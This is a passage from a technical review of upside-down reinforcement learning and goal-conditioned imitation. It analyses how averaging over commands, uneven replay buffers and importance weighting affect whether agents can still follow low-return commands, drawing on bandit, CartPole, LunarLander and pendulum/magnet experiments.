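Because of hindsight labelling, a stored example of reaching outcome e may come from an agent that was aiming for something else, or from a much older policy. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, worked out what an ideal learner does with such a mixture. By Bayes' rule, it learns the policy

π(a | s, e) ∝ Q(s, a, e) × β(a | s)

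Here β(a | s) is the distribution of stored actions in state s, averaged over the agent's goals. Q(s, a, e) measures how likely outcome e is if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows β. The symbol ∝ means the two sides are equal up to a factor that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Each round of training therefore amounts to an averaging step followed by an improvement step. The averaging step merges the policies for all commands into β. The improvement step raises the probability of actions that tend to produce e. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good at reaching e as β. But β may be much worse at reaching e than the policy the agent was already using when commanded to reach e.

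*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) derives the same structure for UDRL and gives a very small example. The agent chooses once between two actions, and there are two possible goals. In a version with a lot of randomness, action a0 reaches goal 0 60% of the time and goal 1 40% of the time, and a1 does the reverse. The best policy always takes the action more likely to reach the commanded goal, and it succeeds 60% of the time.

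Suppose the agent starts with this best policy and receives both commands equally often. Half of the stored actions are a0, so β gives each action a probability of 1/2. For goal 0, the new policy chooses a0 with probability

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 60%

The success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% and stays there in further rounds. In a deterministic version, the right action has a Q of 1 and the wrong one has a Q of 0, so the improvement step completely undoes the averaging. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues prove that the loop cannot converge to the best policy if two goals require different actions one step before the end and every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

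An uneven mix of commands can do much more damage. If goal 0 is commanded nine times as often as goal 1, β gives a0 a probability of 90%. The new policy for goal 1 then chooses the right action only 0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 14% of the time. If each round trains only on the newest episodes, this falls to 11% in the second round and below 1% by the eleventh. By then the agent has almost lost the ability to aim for goal 1, even though it learns perfectly from unlimited data and at least 40% of its episodes still end at goal 1.

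Discarding some of the episodes that ended at goal 0 would not prevent this, because a weight based on which outcome was reached cancels out. Commanding goal 1 more often would help, because it changes which actions enter the average. Keeping older episodes would at least slow the decline, because β would then include the earlier policies.

### When averaging hurts

Eysenbach and colleagues' own illustration is a bandit problem, which has a single state and ends after one action. The action is a number on a line, and the two tasks are equally likely. After one round of averaging and improvement, the policies earn about 13% less than the ones that collected the data. The example supports three formal results:

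- Proposition 3.3 establishes that the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one.
- Proposition 3.4 establishes that it can be worse than the policy that collected the data.
- Proposition 3.5 establishes that repeating the procedure can lower the chance of success in every round.

These results prove that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Eysenbach and colleagues expect averaging to hurt when different tasks involve the same states but require different actions there. If the tasks share no states, averaging has no effect. If they require similar actions in the states they share, averaging can help because each task has more data to learn from.

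The paper also tests a small navigation task with two goals, in which the agent receives one goal nine times as often as the other. The standard method learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one. A modified method, normalised outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning, learned nearly optimal routes to both. It trains a second policy to imitate the buffer without any command, and divides by that policy's probabilities:

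new policy ∝ π(a | s, e) / β(a | s) × β(a | s, e)

The ratio of the first two terms recovers Q. The final term is the agent's previous policy for this command, which replaces the average over all commands.

On the benchmark tasks that Ghosh and colleagues had used for goal-conditioned supervised learning, normalisation improved the median result by only 3%. Eysenbach and colleagues then skewed the data. When the policy that collected the data took a randomly chosen inferior action 95% of the time, normalisation improved the median result by 149%. When they instead restricted the range of goals, the improvement was 62%. The 62% result is weak evidence about rare goals, because the evaluation used the same restricted range as the training. But the larger improvements on skewed data suggest that standard benchmarks, with their fairly even data, can hide the problem.

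For UDRL, the severity depends on how much the commands vary. According to Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues' formulas, training only on segments that run to the end of an episode removes the averaging over horizons but not the averaging over goals. New commands also fall in a narrow band near the best returns, which should keep the averaging within a single round mild, but the buffer combines many rounds, over which the commands rise. If the agent only ever received one command, there would be no averaging over commands, and UDRL would be equivalent to an older method, reward-weighted regression.

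### Rare outcomes in a finite network

A real network has limited capacity and training time. If it cannot fit all its examples, their weights determine where it makes its errors, just as a straight line fitted to a curve lies closest to the most heavily weighted points. All outcomes also share the network's parameters, so each update on a common outcome can change the response to a rare one, which gets few updates of its own to correct the change.

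Large networks can often fit every training example, which removes the need for such compromises. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights still matter in that case. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs in photographs, with 5,000 of each, and weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had practically vanished. The 17 differently weighted models agreed on 82% of test images on average, slightly more than the 78% agreement between models with the same class weights but different random starting points.

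When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the network kept assigning more test images to the other class, even when the remaining examples were given extra weight. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the effect of weighting examples, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A later replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached broadly the same conclusions on toy data and photographs.

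Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why the effect of the weights fades. If a classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, long training with the usual cross-entropy loss pushes it towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and copies do not move that boundary, though the weights do affect how quickly the classifier approaches it. If the examples overlap so that no boundary separates them, the weights also affect the final solution.

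Wang, Chatterji and colleagues attribute the weights' fading influence to the loss function rather than the size of the network. Cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident, which eventually cancels the effect of any fixed weight. They designed a loss that shrinks more slowly, and the weights then kept their influence even on networks that fitted every example. Test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy. Srivastava and colleagues' agents use cross-entropy for discrete actions, so weights could in principle lose their influence on these agents too.

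Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a similar result for squared error, in linear models with more parameters than examples and in very wide networks. Their proof holds even if the example weights change during training, as they do under prioritised sampling, provided they eventually settle above zero. Regularisation changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse. The result does not cover a best-Z buffer, which reduces the weight of discarded episodes to zero.

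Loss weights can matter a great deal before training ends. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights that compensated for the imbalance, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn the rare classes, relative to the common ones, grows roughly with the square root of the imbalance, so an outcome that is 100 times rarer would take about ten times as long to learn.

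None of these experiments used a replay buffer, and Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by the correct answer. The mix of returns in a buffer weights examples by the return, which is part of the input, and this weighting has no effect on an ideal learner. The theoretical results cover both cases because they allow a separate weight for every example, but they require a network that fits its training data almost perfectly. UDRL agents choose their exploratory actions at random, so fitting the data that closely would mean memorising random actions instead of learning how often each action led to a return.

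UDRL agents may also train too briefly for the effect of the weights to fade. At 300 steps per episode, the LunarLander agent's full buffer holds about 180,000 examples. Each round of training makes less than one full pass through them before the buffer's contents change, so even an episode that stays for 50 rounds is trained on only about 32 times. In Byrd and Lipton's test with a language model, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle.

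## The bandit and CartPole experiments behind the forgetting hypothesis

Ashley and colleagues trained UDRL agents on two simple tasks to test whether they could learn commands such as "get more than 3 points". The agents learned the commands on both tasks. On the six-armed bandit, the agent favoured the highest reward that a command allowed, but on CartPole its returns lay near the bottom of the allowed range. This difference was a surprise, and the forgetting hypothesis began as an attempt to explain it. They suspected that the two replay buffers were responsible.

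### Commands for more, less or exactly

Schmidhuber's original proposal includes an extra input called "morethan". It is normally 0, and setting it to 1 changes the command from "get d points" to "get more than d points". To make training examples, Schmidhuber sets the commanded return to half, three-quarters or seven-eighths of what an episode earned. An episode that earned 200 points therefore serves as an example of how to get more than 100, 150 or 175.

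Ashley and colleagues gave the unit a value of −1 for "less than d", 0 for "exactly d" and 1 for "more than d". They also replaced the fixed fractions with comparisons between random pairs of stored episodes, so every threshold is a return that the agent has achieved. If one episode in a pair earned 5 points and the other earned 3, the first episode's action is an example of "more than 3" and the second's is an example of "less than 5". If both earned 5, they give an example of "exactly 5".

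This change gives the buffer more influence. With fixed fractions, an example of "more than 3" can never come from an episode with a return above 6. With pairs, it can come from any stored episode with a return above 3, so if the buffer is full of very high returns, most of the examples will have very high returns too.

The pairing rule printed in the paper cannot have produced the reported results. For episodes i and j, with returns g and actions a, the printed rule trains the network to predict a_i from g_i and the unit, and sets the unit by whether g_j is above or below g_i. Since the program picks episode j at random, the unit carries no information about a_i, and the best the network can do is ignore it. In the bandit, it would learn to choose arm 3 when asked for more than 3. The reported policies respond strongly to the unit, so the target was presumably a_j, the action of the episode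 above or below the threshold, which differs from the printed target by one subscript. The paper does not link to code that would confirm this.

### Two tasks and two buffers

In the bandit, each episode was a single pull of one of six arms, and arm i always gave i points. The agent acted only on "more than" commands. In each iteration, the program added 16 new pulls to a buffer of 100 episodes and then ran 16 training steps. Each step sampled 16 episodes and used them twice, once in random pairs and once with each episode paired with itself to guarantee "exactly" examples. Each iteration therefore used 512 examples. The results are averages over 10 runs of 25,000 pulls.

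CartPole gives one point for every step the pole stays up, so an episode's return is its length. Here the buffer was unbounded, and each iteration added five episodes. The program then trained on 800 batches of 256 samples and paired up each batch in seven ways, for about 1.4 million examples per iteration. Ashley and colleagues made 30 runs of 500,000 steps.

| Command | Six-armed bandit | CartPole |
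|---|---|---|
| Less than d | Mostly arm d − 1 | Return far below d |
| Exactly d | Nearly always arm d | Return close to d, but a little short at the high end |
| More than d | Mostly arm 6 | Return slightly above d for most values of d |

The bandit result surprised Ashley and colleagues. An agent can satisfy a command to get less than 4 points by pulling arm 1, 2 or 3, and nothing in the supervised loss favours arm 3.

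### From rising commands to forgetting

Their explanation has four steps:

1. The agent's commands demand larger and larger returns as training goes on.
2. The buffer holds only 100 episodes, so the large returns that these commands produce increasingly fill it.
3. Training therefore over-samples large returns.
4. As a result, the agent is prone to "a specific form of forgetting".

Ashley and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and leave the last two steps vague. They do not say what the over-sampling is relative to or what the agent forgets. The most likely candidate is how to obey commands for low returns, a risk that Schmidhuber, as well as Srivastava and colleagues, had already pointed out.

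The second step depends on the buffer's retention rule, which the paper does not state. The implementation follows Srivastava and colleagues' implementation, which used a best-Z buffer. A best-100 buffer would soon have held only pulls of arm 6, since even random pulling produces 100 of them in about 600 episodes. Every pair after that would be a tie at 6, and the remaining 98% of the run would teach the agent only how to get exactly 6. The agent would have had to learn every other command in roughly the first 1,200 updates, which seems too few for such clear-cut results. A first-in-first-out buffer is more likely, and it also fits the second step better, because the rising commands in that step fill the buffer without a selection rule.

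The first step has a limit in this task. Srivastava and colleagues' procedure sets the commanded return to at least the average of the best stored episodes. Once those are all pulls of arm 6, the next command is "more than 6", which no arm can satisfy and no training example illustrates. Ashley and colleagues do not explain how they handled this. If the agent responded to the impossible command by pulling various arms, low returns would have kept entering the buffer.

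### A preference among correct answers

An uneven buffer can make the agent favour high rewards without any forgetting. Under the formula for range commands, an ideal learner given the command "more than d" chooses among the valid arms in proportion to their shares of the buffer. Suppose arms 1 to 6 make up 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% of the buffer. For "more than 3", arms 4 to 6 are valid, so the agent pulls arm 6 in 60/90, or 67%, of cases. For "less than 4", arms 1 to 3 are valid, so it pulls arm 3 in half of cases. With an even buffer, both figures would be 33%.

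| Command | Valid arms | Highest valid arm, uneven buffer | Highest valid arm, even buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 2 to 6 | 61% | 20% |
| More than 3 | 4 to 6 | 67% | 33% |
| Less than 4 | 1 to 3 | 50% | 33% |
| Less than 6 | 1 to 5 | 50% | 20% |

All of these arms obey the command, so the buffer has changed which correct arm the agent prefers without making it lose an ability. The "exactly" commands are a better test for forgetting because only one arm is correct for each. The final policy passed that test, still pulling arm 1 when the command was for exactly 1 point.

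A surplus of arm 6 would not by itself explain the results for "less than". If arm 6 held 90% of the buffer and the other arms 2% each, the agent would answer "more than 3" with arm 6 in 96% of cases. But it would answer "less than 4" with arms 1, 2 and 3 equally often, just as it would with an even buffer. It would favour arm 3 only if arm 3 were more common in the buffer than arms 1 and 2.

Rising commands could produce such a buffer. While the agent is trying to get more than 2 points, arm 3 is still a valid choice but arms 1 and 2 are not. A small buffer soon loses most of its pulls of arms 1 and 2, so nearly all the remaining examples of "less than 4" are pulls of arm 3. When the commands rise further, arm 3 becomes rare too, and the network gets little further training on "less than 4".

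The network might at first answer "less than 4" with all three arms and later learn to avoid two of them, which would be forgetting of a sort. But Ashley and colleagues report only the final policies, and a single measurement at the end of training cannot show whether the agent lost something it once had.

The uneven buffer also makes some commands very rare in training. A random pair gives an example of "less than 4" only if one episode earned exactly 4 points and the other earned less. This happens in 1% of pairs, compared with 8% for an even buffer. An example of "less than 2" requires one pull of arm 2 and one of arm 1, which occurs in 0.06% of pairs, or about once in every six or seven iterations. An ideal learner would still learn these commands, but a real network may forget them between examples.

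The bandit network was partly protected against forgetting because each possible return had its own input (a one-hot encoding). Training on "exactly 6" left the input weights for a return of 1 unchanged, although the output layer was shared. The bandit is therefore a fairly mild test of forgetting. A network that reads the commanded return as a single number, as Srivastava and colleagues' networks do, uses the same input weights for high and low commands.

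### Why the CartPole results point the other way

Ashley and colleagues recognised that CartPole seems to contradict their hypothesis, because large returns accumulate in that buffer too, yet the agent's returns lie near the low end of the valid range. They note that the buffer is unbounded, and argue that as large returns build up, a training example becomes more likely to mean "less than" and less likely to mean "more than".

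Under random pairing, this cannot be true of the examples as a whole. For any two episodes with different returns, the program is as likely to use the lower return as a threshold for the higher-return episode as the other way round. The first choice gives a "more than" example and the second gives a "less than" example, so the two kinds are equally common on average, whatever the buffer contains. More ties make both kinds equally rarer.

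The shares can diverge for a particular commanded return, but in the opposite direction to the one Ashley and colleagues describe. If 20% of stored episodes last longer than 100 steps early in training and 60% do later, then the share of "more than" examples among those with a threshold of 100 also rises from 20% to 60%.

Their argument does hold for the actions of a particular stored episode. As longer episodes accumulate, the program is more likely to pair an old 20-step episode with a longer one and then use the old episode's actions as examples of "less than". But an ideal learner's response to "less than 100" would depend only on the mix of episodes shorter than 100 steps.

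### Short episodes in an unbounded buffer

A simpler explanation is that the unbounded buffer still contains all the short episodes from early in training. There can be many of these even if they take up only a small share of the run's steps. For example, 960 episodes of 20 steps each use less than 4% of a 500,000-step run. If all later episodes last 500 steps, the rest of the run has room for only about 960 more, so the short episodes make up half of the buffer. They also supply half of the training examples if the program picks an episode first and then a step within it, as Srivastava and colleagues' program does.

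A simplified version of CartPole shows how this could produce both unexplained results. Suppose a single wrong action ends an episode, the state doesn't indicate how long the episode will last, and the 500-step episodes end at a time limit without a fall. The command is "more than 200", and the program lowers the threshold by one after each step.

For the first 200 steps, the agent imitates only stored segments that lasted longer than the threshold, so it never picks the action that ends the episode. After that, the command is "more than 0", which every stored segment satisfies, so the agent imitates the whole buffer. In the short episodes, one step in 20 is fatal, and these episodes supply half of the examples, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step. On average it lasts about 40 more steps and finishes with a return of 240, slightly above the threshold. Without the short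 episodes in the buffer, it would continue to the limit of 500.

Under the command "less than 200", the agent imitates every step of the short episodes and the last 199 steps of the long ones. Its chance of falling is about 3.6% per step from the start, so it lasts 27 steps on average, far below the threshold.

Real CartPole is more complicated, because a fall usually takes several bad actions and the pole's angle indicates a good deal about how soon the episode will end. Even so, a "more than" command stops constraining the agent once it has passed the threshold, and the rest of the buffer then determines how long it keeps going. This can't happen in the bandit, where every episode ends after one pull, so the two tasks could give opposite results even with the same kind of buffer.

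Ashley and colleagues do not report how long their stored episodes were. The closest evidence comes from Arulkumaran and colleagues, who also trained a UDRL agent on CartPole, with a 500-step limit and a different network. The worst 1,000 episodes from that agent's training had an average return of 162 and a standard deviation of 195. Such a wide spread around a low average suggests that several hundred episodes were very short and others were much longer.

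The choice of horizon is also a problem, because in CartPole the number of points still to come equals the number of steps left. If the program took the horizon from the episode that supplied the action, the horizon would give the exact number of steps left in that episode, and the network could ignore the rest of the command. If it took the horizon from the threshold episode, as the corrected rule implies, the network would train on commands such as "more than 100 points within 100 steps", which are impossible if taken literally. The paper does not state which horizons accompanied the test commands.

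### What the comparison cannot separate

Ashley and colleagues did not vary the size of the buffer while keeping everything else the same, so their experiments do not show that a small buffer causes the preference for high rewards. The two experiments differ in the task, the network, the optimiser, the buffer and the amount of training, which was 32 examples per new episode in the bandit and nearly 290,000 in CartPole. No run keeps the commands fixed, so the effect of rising commands is also untested.

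Ashley and colleagues suggest that forgetting may partly explain why UDRL has had its greatest successes on fixed datasets. The idea is plausible, since a fixed dataset does not fill up with high returns as the agent improves. But a fixed dataset also spares the agent from having to find good episodes for itself, and some of the best-known successes, such as the Decision Transformer, used a more powerful kind of network.

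Repeated rounds of training cause problems even without a buffer, and one of them is averaging over commands. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues prove that from the second round onwards, a tiny change in the randomness of the environment can cause a sudden change in the learned policy. They also show that this does little harm to performance when the environment is almost deterministic. An agent trained once on a fixed dataset stops after the first round.

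UDRL agents that collect their own data also have a more mixed record than the suggestion implies. Srivastava and colleagues' agents beat two standard methods, DQN and A2C, on a video-game task called TakeCover, and beat TRPO and PPO on Swimmer. On InvertedDoublePendulum they learned much more slowly than the alternatives, and some runs failed. All of these agents used best-Z buffers, which favour high returns more strongly than rising commands alone would. The agents could still earn high returns, but this is weak evidence of how well they obeyed commands for low ones.

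In the same year, the same four researchers, Arulkumaran and colleagues, described nearly the opposite problem. They write that UDRL exposes the difficulty of continual learning, especially proactive interference, in which old learning gets in the way of new learning. They add that resetting the network's weights has helped with more complex agents. A reset erases every ability that the buffer's current contents cannot restore, so it would be a strange remedy if forgetting were the main obstacle. But one agent could have both problems if its network were slow to adapt to high returns early in training and forgot low ones later.

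### Later evidence

No later study appears to have tested the hypothesis directly. The closest is Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues' *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (2025). Their agent has a network that takes a desired return as input and outputs the weights of a complete policy. To stop some ranges of return from dominating training, they divided the buffer into buckets by return and set the chance of sampling each bucket independently of the number of policies in it.

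Di Ventura and colleagues compared four buffer strategies on three simulated control tasks, with 20 runs of each. They conclude that the buckets, along with a tuned weighting of them, were crucial for stable training and made learning less likely to stall. This supports the idea that an unbalanced buffer can harm a UDRL agent. But the comparison measured the returns the agents earned as training progressed, not whether they could still produce low returns on command. In a separate test, the full method did follow commands across the range of returns. Without the same test for the other strategies, it is unclear whether the buckets were responsible.

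*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) directly tests how buffer size affects forgetting in Q-learning, a value-learning method. It measures forgetting by how far the learner's predictions violate a standard of self-consistency. Small buffers led to high and unstable forgetting, which matches the part of the hypothesis that says a restrictive buffer causes forgetting. Agents performed best with buffers of intermediate size. However, some of the instability with small buffers may come from Q-learning's shifting targets, which a UDRL agent does not have.

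## What a policy forgets when the buffer narrows

Researchers use the word "forgetting" for several different events. Suppose a LunarLander agent could once crash on command, and its best-Z buffer has since filled with good landings. Any of these may have happened:

- The data are gone. The buffer holds no crashes, so the agent can no longer train on one.
- The behaviour is gone. The network no longer crashes under a command for −100 points, although it once did.
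- The behaviour is still available but no longer preferred. The network can still crash on command, but it does something else when it has a choice. For example, it may once have answered "less than 200" with a crash and now answer with a clumsy landing.

A policy often forgets a behaviour when the buffer loses the data for it. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated cars practised perpendicular parking for 500,000 steps and then switched to diagonal parking. An agent trained with PPO, which has no replay buffer, quickly became much worse at perpendicular parking. An agent trained with SAC, which had a buffer of a million steps, kept the old skill while enough of the old samples remained, but forgot it as samples from newer tasks displaced them.

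An agent can also lose a behaviour while it still has the data. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained an agent on four small grid-world tasks in turn, with an unbounded buffer. The agent learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on episodes the model generates. In all three runs it lost much of its skill at one task, SimpleCrossing, finishing with average returns of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6. Yet its model still distinguished rewarded steps from unrewarded ones in SimpleCrossing about as well as when the agent first learned the task.

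People can easily mistake a change in a policy's preferences for a lost ability if nobody gives the command that would reveal the difference. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes an extreme case in language models, "mass forgetting", in which the old behaviour's share of the probability falls to zero.

### Telling the three apart

Counting the stored episodes shows whether the data are gone. To check the behaviour, an experimenter can ask the trained agent for a series of returns from low to high and record what it gets. The experimenter should repeat the test on copies of the network saved earlier in training, because an agent that can't crash on command may never have learned to.

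If the agent fails the sweep, the experimenter can retrain it on saved copies of the old episodes and count the updates it needs to recover. A new network trained on the same episodes provides a comparison. If the old network recovers much faster, it had kept much of what the behaviour requires.

| | Old episodes in the buffer | Response to the old command | Retraining on old episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
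| Data gone | None | May still be correct | Requires copies saved elsewhere |
| Behaviour gone | Some or none | Wrong, but correct earlier in training | Recovery time indicates how much the network kept |
| No longer preferred | Some or none | Correct | Unnecessary |

In Nijjer's test of such a recovery, the policy practised on imagined episodes that started from stored SimpleCrossing states and learned to imitate the best quarter of them. It reached a return of 0.75 after 2,000, 3,500 and 7,500 updates in the three runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting states failed to restore the skill in 20,000 updates. UDRL also learns by imitation, using recorded actions, so it may be less likely to lose a behaviour while its buffer still holds examples of it.

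The recovery times are hard to interpret without knowing how long a new policy takes to learn the same skill. Two of the three policies also started retraining at a return of 0.66, so they had lost only part of the skill.

In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO agents alternated between SimpleCrossing and an empty grid, and each time they forgot SimpleCrossing and then relearned it. In six of the runs, forgetting took longer as training went on, so a skill an agent has relearned several times may be harder to lose.

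### The command sweep in upside-down reinforcement learning

Srivastava and colleagues gave their trained agents a range of desired returns to find out whether the agents responded to the command or had learned only one high-scoring policy. The experiment also tests their warning that a best-Z buffer may leave an agent unable to obey commands for low returns.

Researchers gave a LunarLander agent a range of desired returns and averaged the returns it obtained over 100 episodes for each. The correlation between desired and obtained returns was about 0.98, even though the later stages of training had mostly used episodes close to the maximum return. They concluded that the agent "remembered" how to get lower returns from earlier in training.

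Those later stages were long. If an episode lasts 300 steps, the 10 million steps of training contain about 33,000 episodes and 250,000 updates. The buffer began discarding its worst episodes after the first 600.

An agent can have a high correlation without obeying each command precisely. One that always got exactly half the desired return would have a correlation of 1. The averages could also combine very different outcomes. An agent that crashed for −100 points in 43% of episodes and landed for 250 in the rest would average about 100 without scoring close to 100 in any episode.

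In the paper's appendix, several other randomly selected agents showed a strong correlation between desired and obtained return, both on LunarLander and on a sparse version that gives all reward at the last step. But another agent on the sparse version scored more than 200 points for most commands, and scored less only when the desired return was very low. It differed from one of the agents that showed the strong correlation only in its random seed for training.

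The sparse version of LunarLander is a stricter test of whether a network can still follow commands that are no longer in its buffer. In ordinary LunarLander, the later steps of good landings still supply some commands for low returns. In the sparse version, the remaining return is the same at every step of an episode, so a buffer that holds only good landings contains no commands for low returns. At least one agent still followed such commands after its buffer had narrowed this far.

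The sweep is less informative on TakeCover, where an agent dodges fireballs and gets a point for each step it survives. Srivastava and colleagues explain that returns below 200 are impossible there and that high returns are increasingly hard to achieve. Commanding a higher return therefore increased the spread of the achieved returns more than their average.

The choice of horizon complicates the comparison. On TakeCover the number of points equals the number of steps, so Srivastava and colleagues set the horizon equal to the desired return. On LunarLander they used the horizon from the end of training for every command, so even a command to crash came with the horizon of a good landing. An agent that failed to follow such a command might have followed one with a more realistic horizon.

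These sweeps all took place at the end of training, so the disobedient agent may never have learned to produce low returns. For the obedient agents, a useful control would be a new network trained only on the final buffer. If it also obeyed commands for low returns, the obedient agents could be generalising from good episodes rather than remembering bad ones.

### Why a network can keep what its buffer has lost

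Discarding an episode doesn't change the network. It only ends further training on that episode, so any damage to the behaviour comes from updates on other examples. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, give a formula for this damage. If f(x) is the network's output for input x, one step of gradient descent on a training example x_t changes it by approximately

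−α × L′(x_t) × ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x_t)⟩

Here α is the learning rate, and L′(x_t) is the rate at which the loss changes with the output for x_t. The term in angle brackets is the overlap between the gradients for the two inputs. It is large when both outputs depend on the same parameters in similar ways. If it is zero, training on x_t leaves the output for x almost unchanged.

An old behaviour can therefore survive if the overlap is small or if the updates cancel out. Once a UDRL network's action probabilities match the frequencies in its buffer, some examples raise a probability and others lower it, and the average change is zero.

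The design of Srivastava and colleagues' network probably doesn't keep the overlap small. In the tuned LunarLander agent, the weights of the first layer are a linear function of the command. The program first multiplies the desired return by 0.015 and the horizon by 0.03, so the commands (250, 300) and (50, 300) become (3.75, 9) and (0.75, 9). A plain gradient step on the high command changes the first-layer weights for that command in proportion to

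3.75² + 9² + 1 = 96.1

and the weights for the low command in proportion to

3.75 × 0.75 + 9² + 1 = 84.8

The 1 comes from a constant term in the linear function. The low command therefore receives 88% of the change, mainly because the two commands have the same horizon. These agents used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step, so the true figure would differ. Even so, the successful sweeps seem more likely to result from cancelling updates than from separate weights for high and low commands.

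A network may also keep much of what it learned even when its output is wrong. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, trained image classifiers on a series of tasks, then froze the internal features and trained a new output layer on the old data. They call the loss shallow forgetting if the new layer restores the accuracy, and deep forgetting if the features no longer distinguish the old classes. Small replay buffers were enough to prevent deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting persisted until the buffer held nearly all the old data. One could run the same check on a UDRL agent by retraining only its output layer on old episodes.

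Their theory explains how traces of missing data can last. Late in training, updates change the features only in the directions that separate the classes still in the data. In all other directions, the average features of a missing class stay the same unless training uses weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update. After n updates, weight decay multiplies this trace by

(1 − ηλ)^n

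where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, half the trace would remain after about 139,000 updates.

Srivastava and colleagues used no weight decay, so by this formula the trace would not shrink. It could still become harder to use, because the missing classes become harder to tell apart as the features of the current classes grow, and weight decay would have limited that growth. The theory also assumes that the classifier has fully converged on its training data. It may not apply to a UDRL agent that is still exploring, because the agent's data keeps changing.

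### The pendulum and magnet experiments

The most detailed experiments on narrow buffers are older and used value-learning agents. *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* (De Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2018) compared buffers on two simulated tasks. In the first, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent must swing it to one side to build momentum. In the second, four electromagnets under a track have to move a steel ball to a fixed position. Each task has only two state variables, position and velocity.

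The agent was DDPG, which trains two networks. The critic estimates the return that will follow from an action, and the actor learns to choose actions with high estimates. The main comparison worked as follows:

1. Each episode lasted four seconds, or 200 steps. One agent had a first-in-first-out buffer of 10,000 steps, which holds the latest 50 episodes, and sampled from it uniformly.
2. The other agent kept all 400,000 steps of the run and used prioritised replay.
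3. Both agents explored by adding random noise to their actions. The noise fell to 10% of its original strength by episode 500 and then stayed there. De Bruin and colleagues wanted to imitate training on real robots, where exploration causes wear and damage.
4. They ran 50 trials of each experiment and scored the agents on a scale where 0 is a random controller and 1 is a near-optimal one calculated from the true physics.

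On the pendulum, the agent that kept all its experiences reliably found a near-optimal policy. The agent with the 50-episode buffer did much worse, and its performance declined as exploration fell. On the magnet task, the agent with the 50-episode buffer did better, and keeping all experiences significantly limited the other agent's final performance.

Because this comparison changed both the retention rule and the sampling rule, De Bruin and colleagues also varied them separately. What the buffer retained mattered most, while prioritised replay mainly affected the speed of learning. On the pendulum, a buffer of only 10,000 steps filled by reservoir sampling worked as well as keeping everything. It was the same size as the small first-in-first-out buffer but more varied, so the first-in-first-out buffer failed because its contents were too similar.

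### How the pendulum agent lost a direction

De Bruin and colleagues illustrate the failure with a single run. After 100 episodes, the agent could swing the pendulum up in either direction but preferred one, which it kept to for the next 300 episodes. As the noise fell, the buffer filled with similar swings, and by episode 390 the policy could no longer swing the pendulum up in the other direction.

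Because both directions earn the same reward, losing one does no immediate harm, but the agent's preference can easily flip. When it does, the agent enters states on which the critic has not recently trained, and the critic's errors can push the actor towards bad actions. The small buffer also fills quickly with the new kind of swing, so the training data change abruptly. In the illustrated run, the preference flipped several times in quick succession. By episode 507 the agent could no longer balance the pendulum at all.

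The decline in average performance across the 50 trials fits this explanation, but the detailed sequence comes from one run that De Bruin and colleagues chose as an illustration.

Testing a UDRL agent across a range of desired returns would not reveal that it had forgotten how to swing the pendulum in one direction, because a swing in either direction would satisfy the same command. An experimenter would also have to vary the starting state, for example by starting the pendulum with a push in the neglected direction.

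### Why keeping everything hurt the magnet agent

The force from each magnet is a strongly nonlinear function of the ball's position. De Bruin and colleagues argue that the critic must therefore be very accurate in the states the agent visits, and that fitting it to all past experience may reduce this accuracy.

Networks with more than 40 times as many parameters helped the agent learn more successfully from the full buffer. The agent still did worse than agents with either size of network that trained on recent data.

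### Adding random states and actions

To test whether the variety of the data explained these results, De Bruin and colleagues altered some experiences before storing them in a first-in-first-out buffer. They replaced either the state or the action with a random one, then used the simulator to calculate the correct next state and reward. The altered experiences accurately recorded how the environment behaves, but covered situations the agent had not been in. They varied the altered share from 0% to 100% and used buffers of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps, equivalent to 5, 50 and 500 episodes.

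On the pendulum, altering some of the experiences made learning much more stable. Random states and random actions both helped, most of all with the smaller buffers. On the magnet task, random states made performance significantly worse. A well-chosen share of random actions slightly improved stability and speed, perhaps because the magnetic force depends linearly on the agent's action, even though its dependence on position is complicated.

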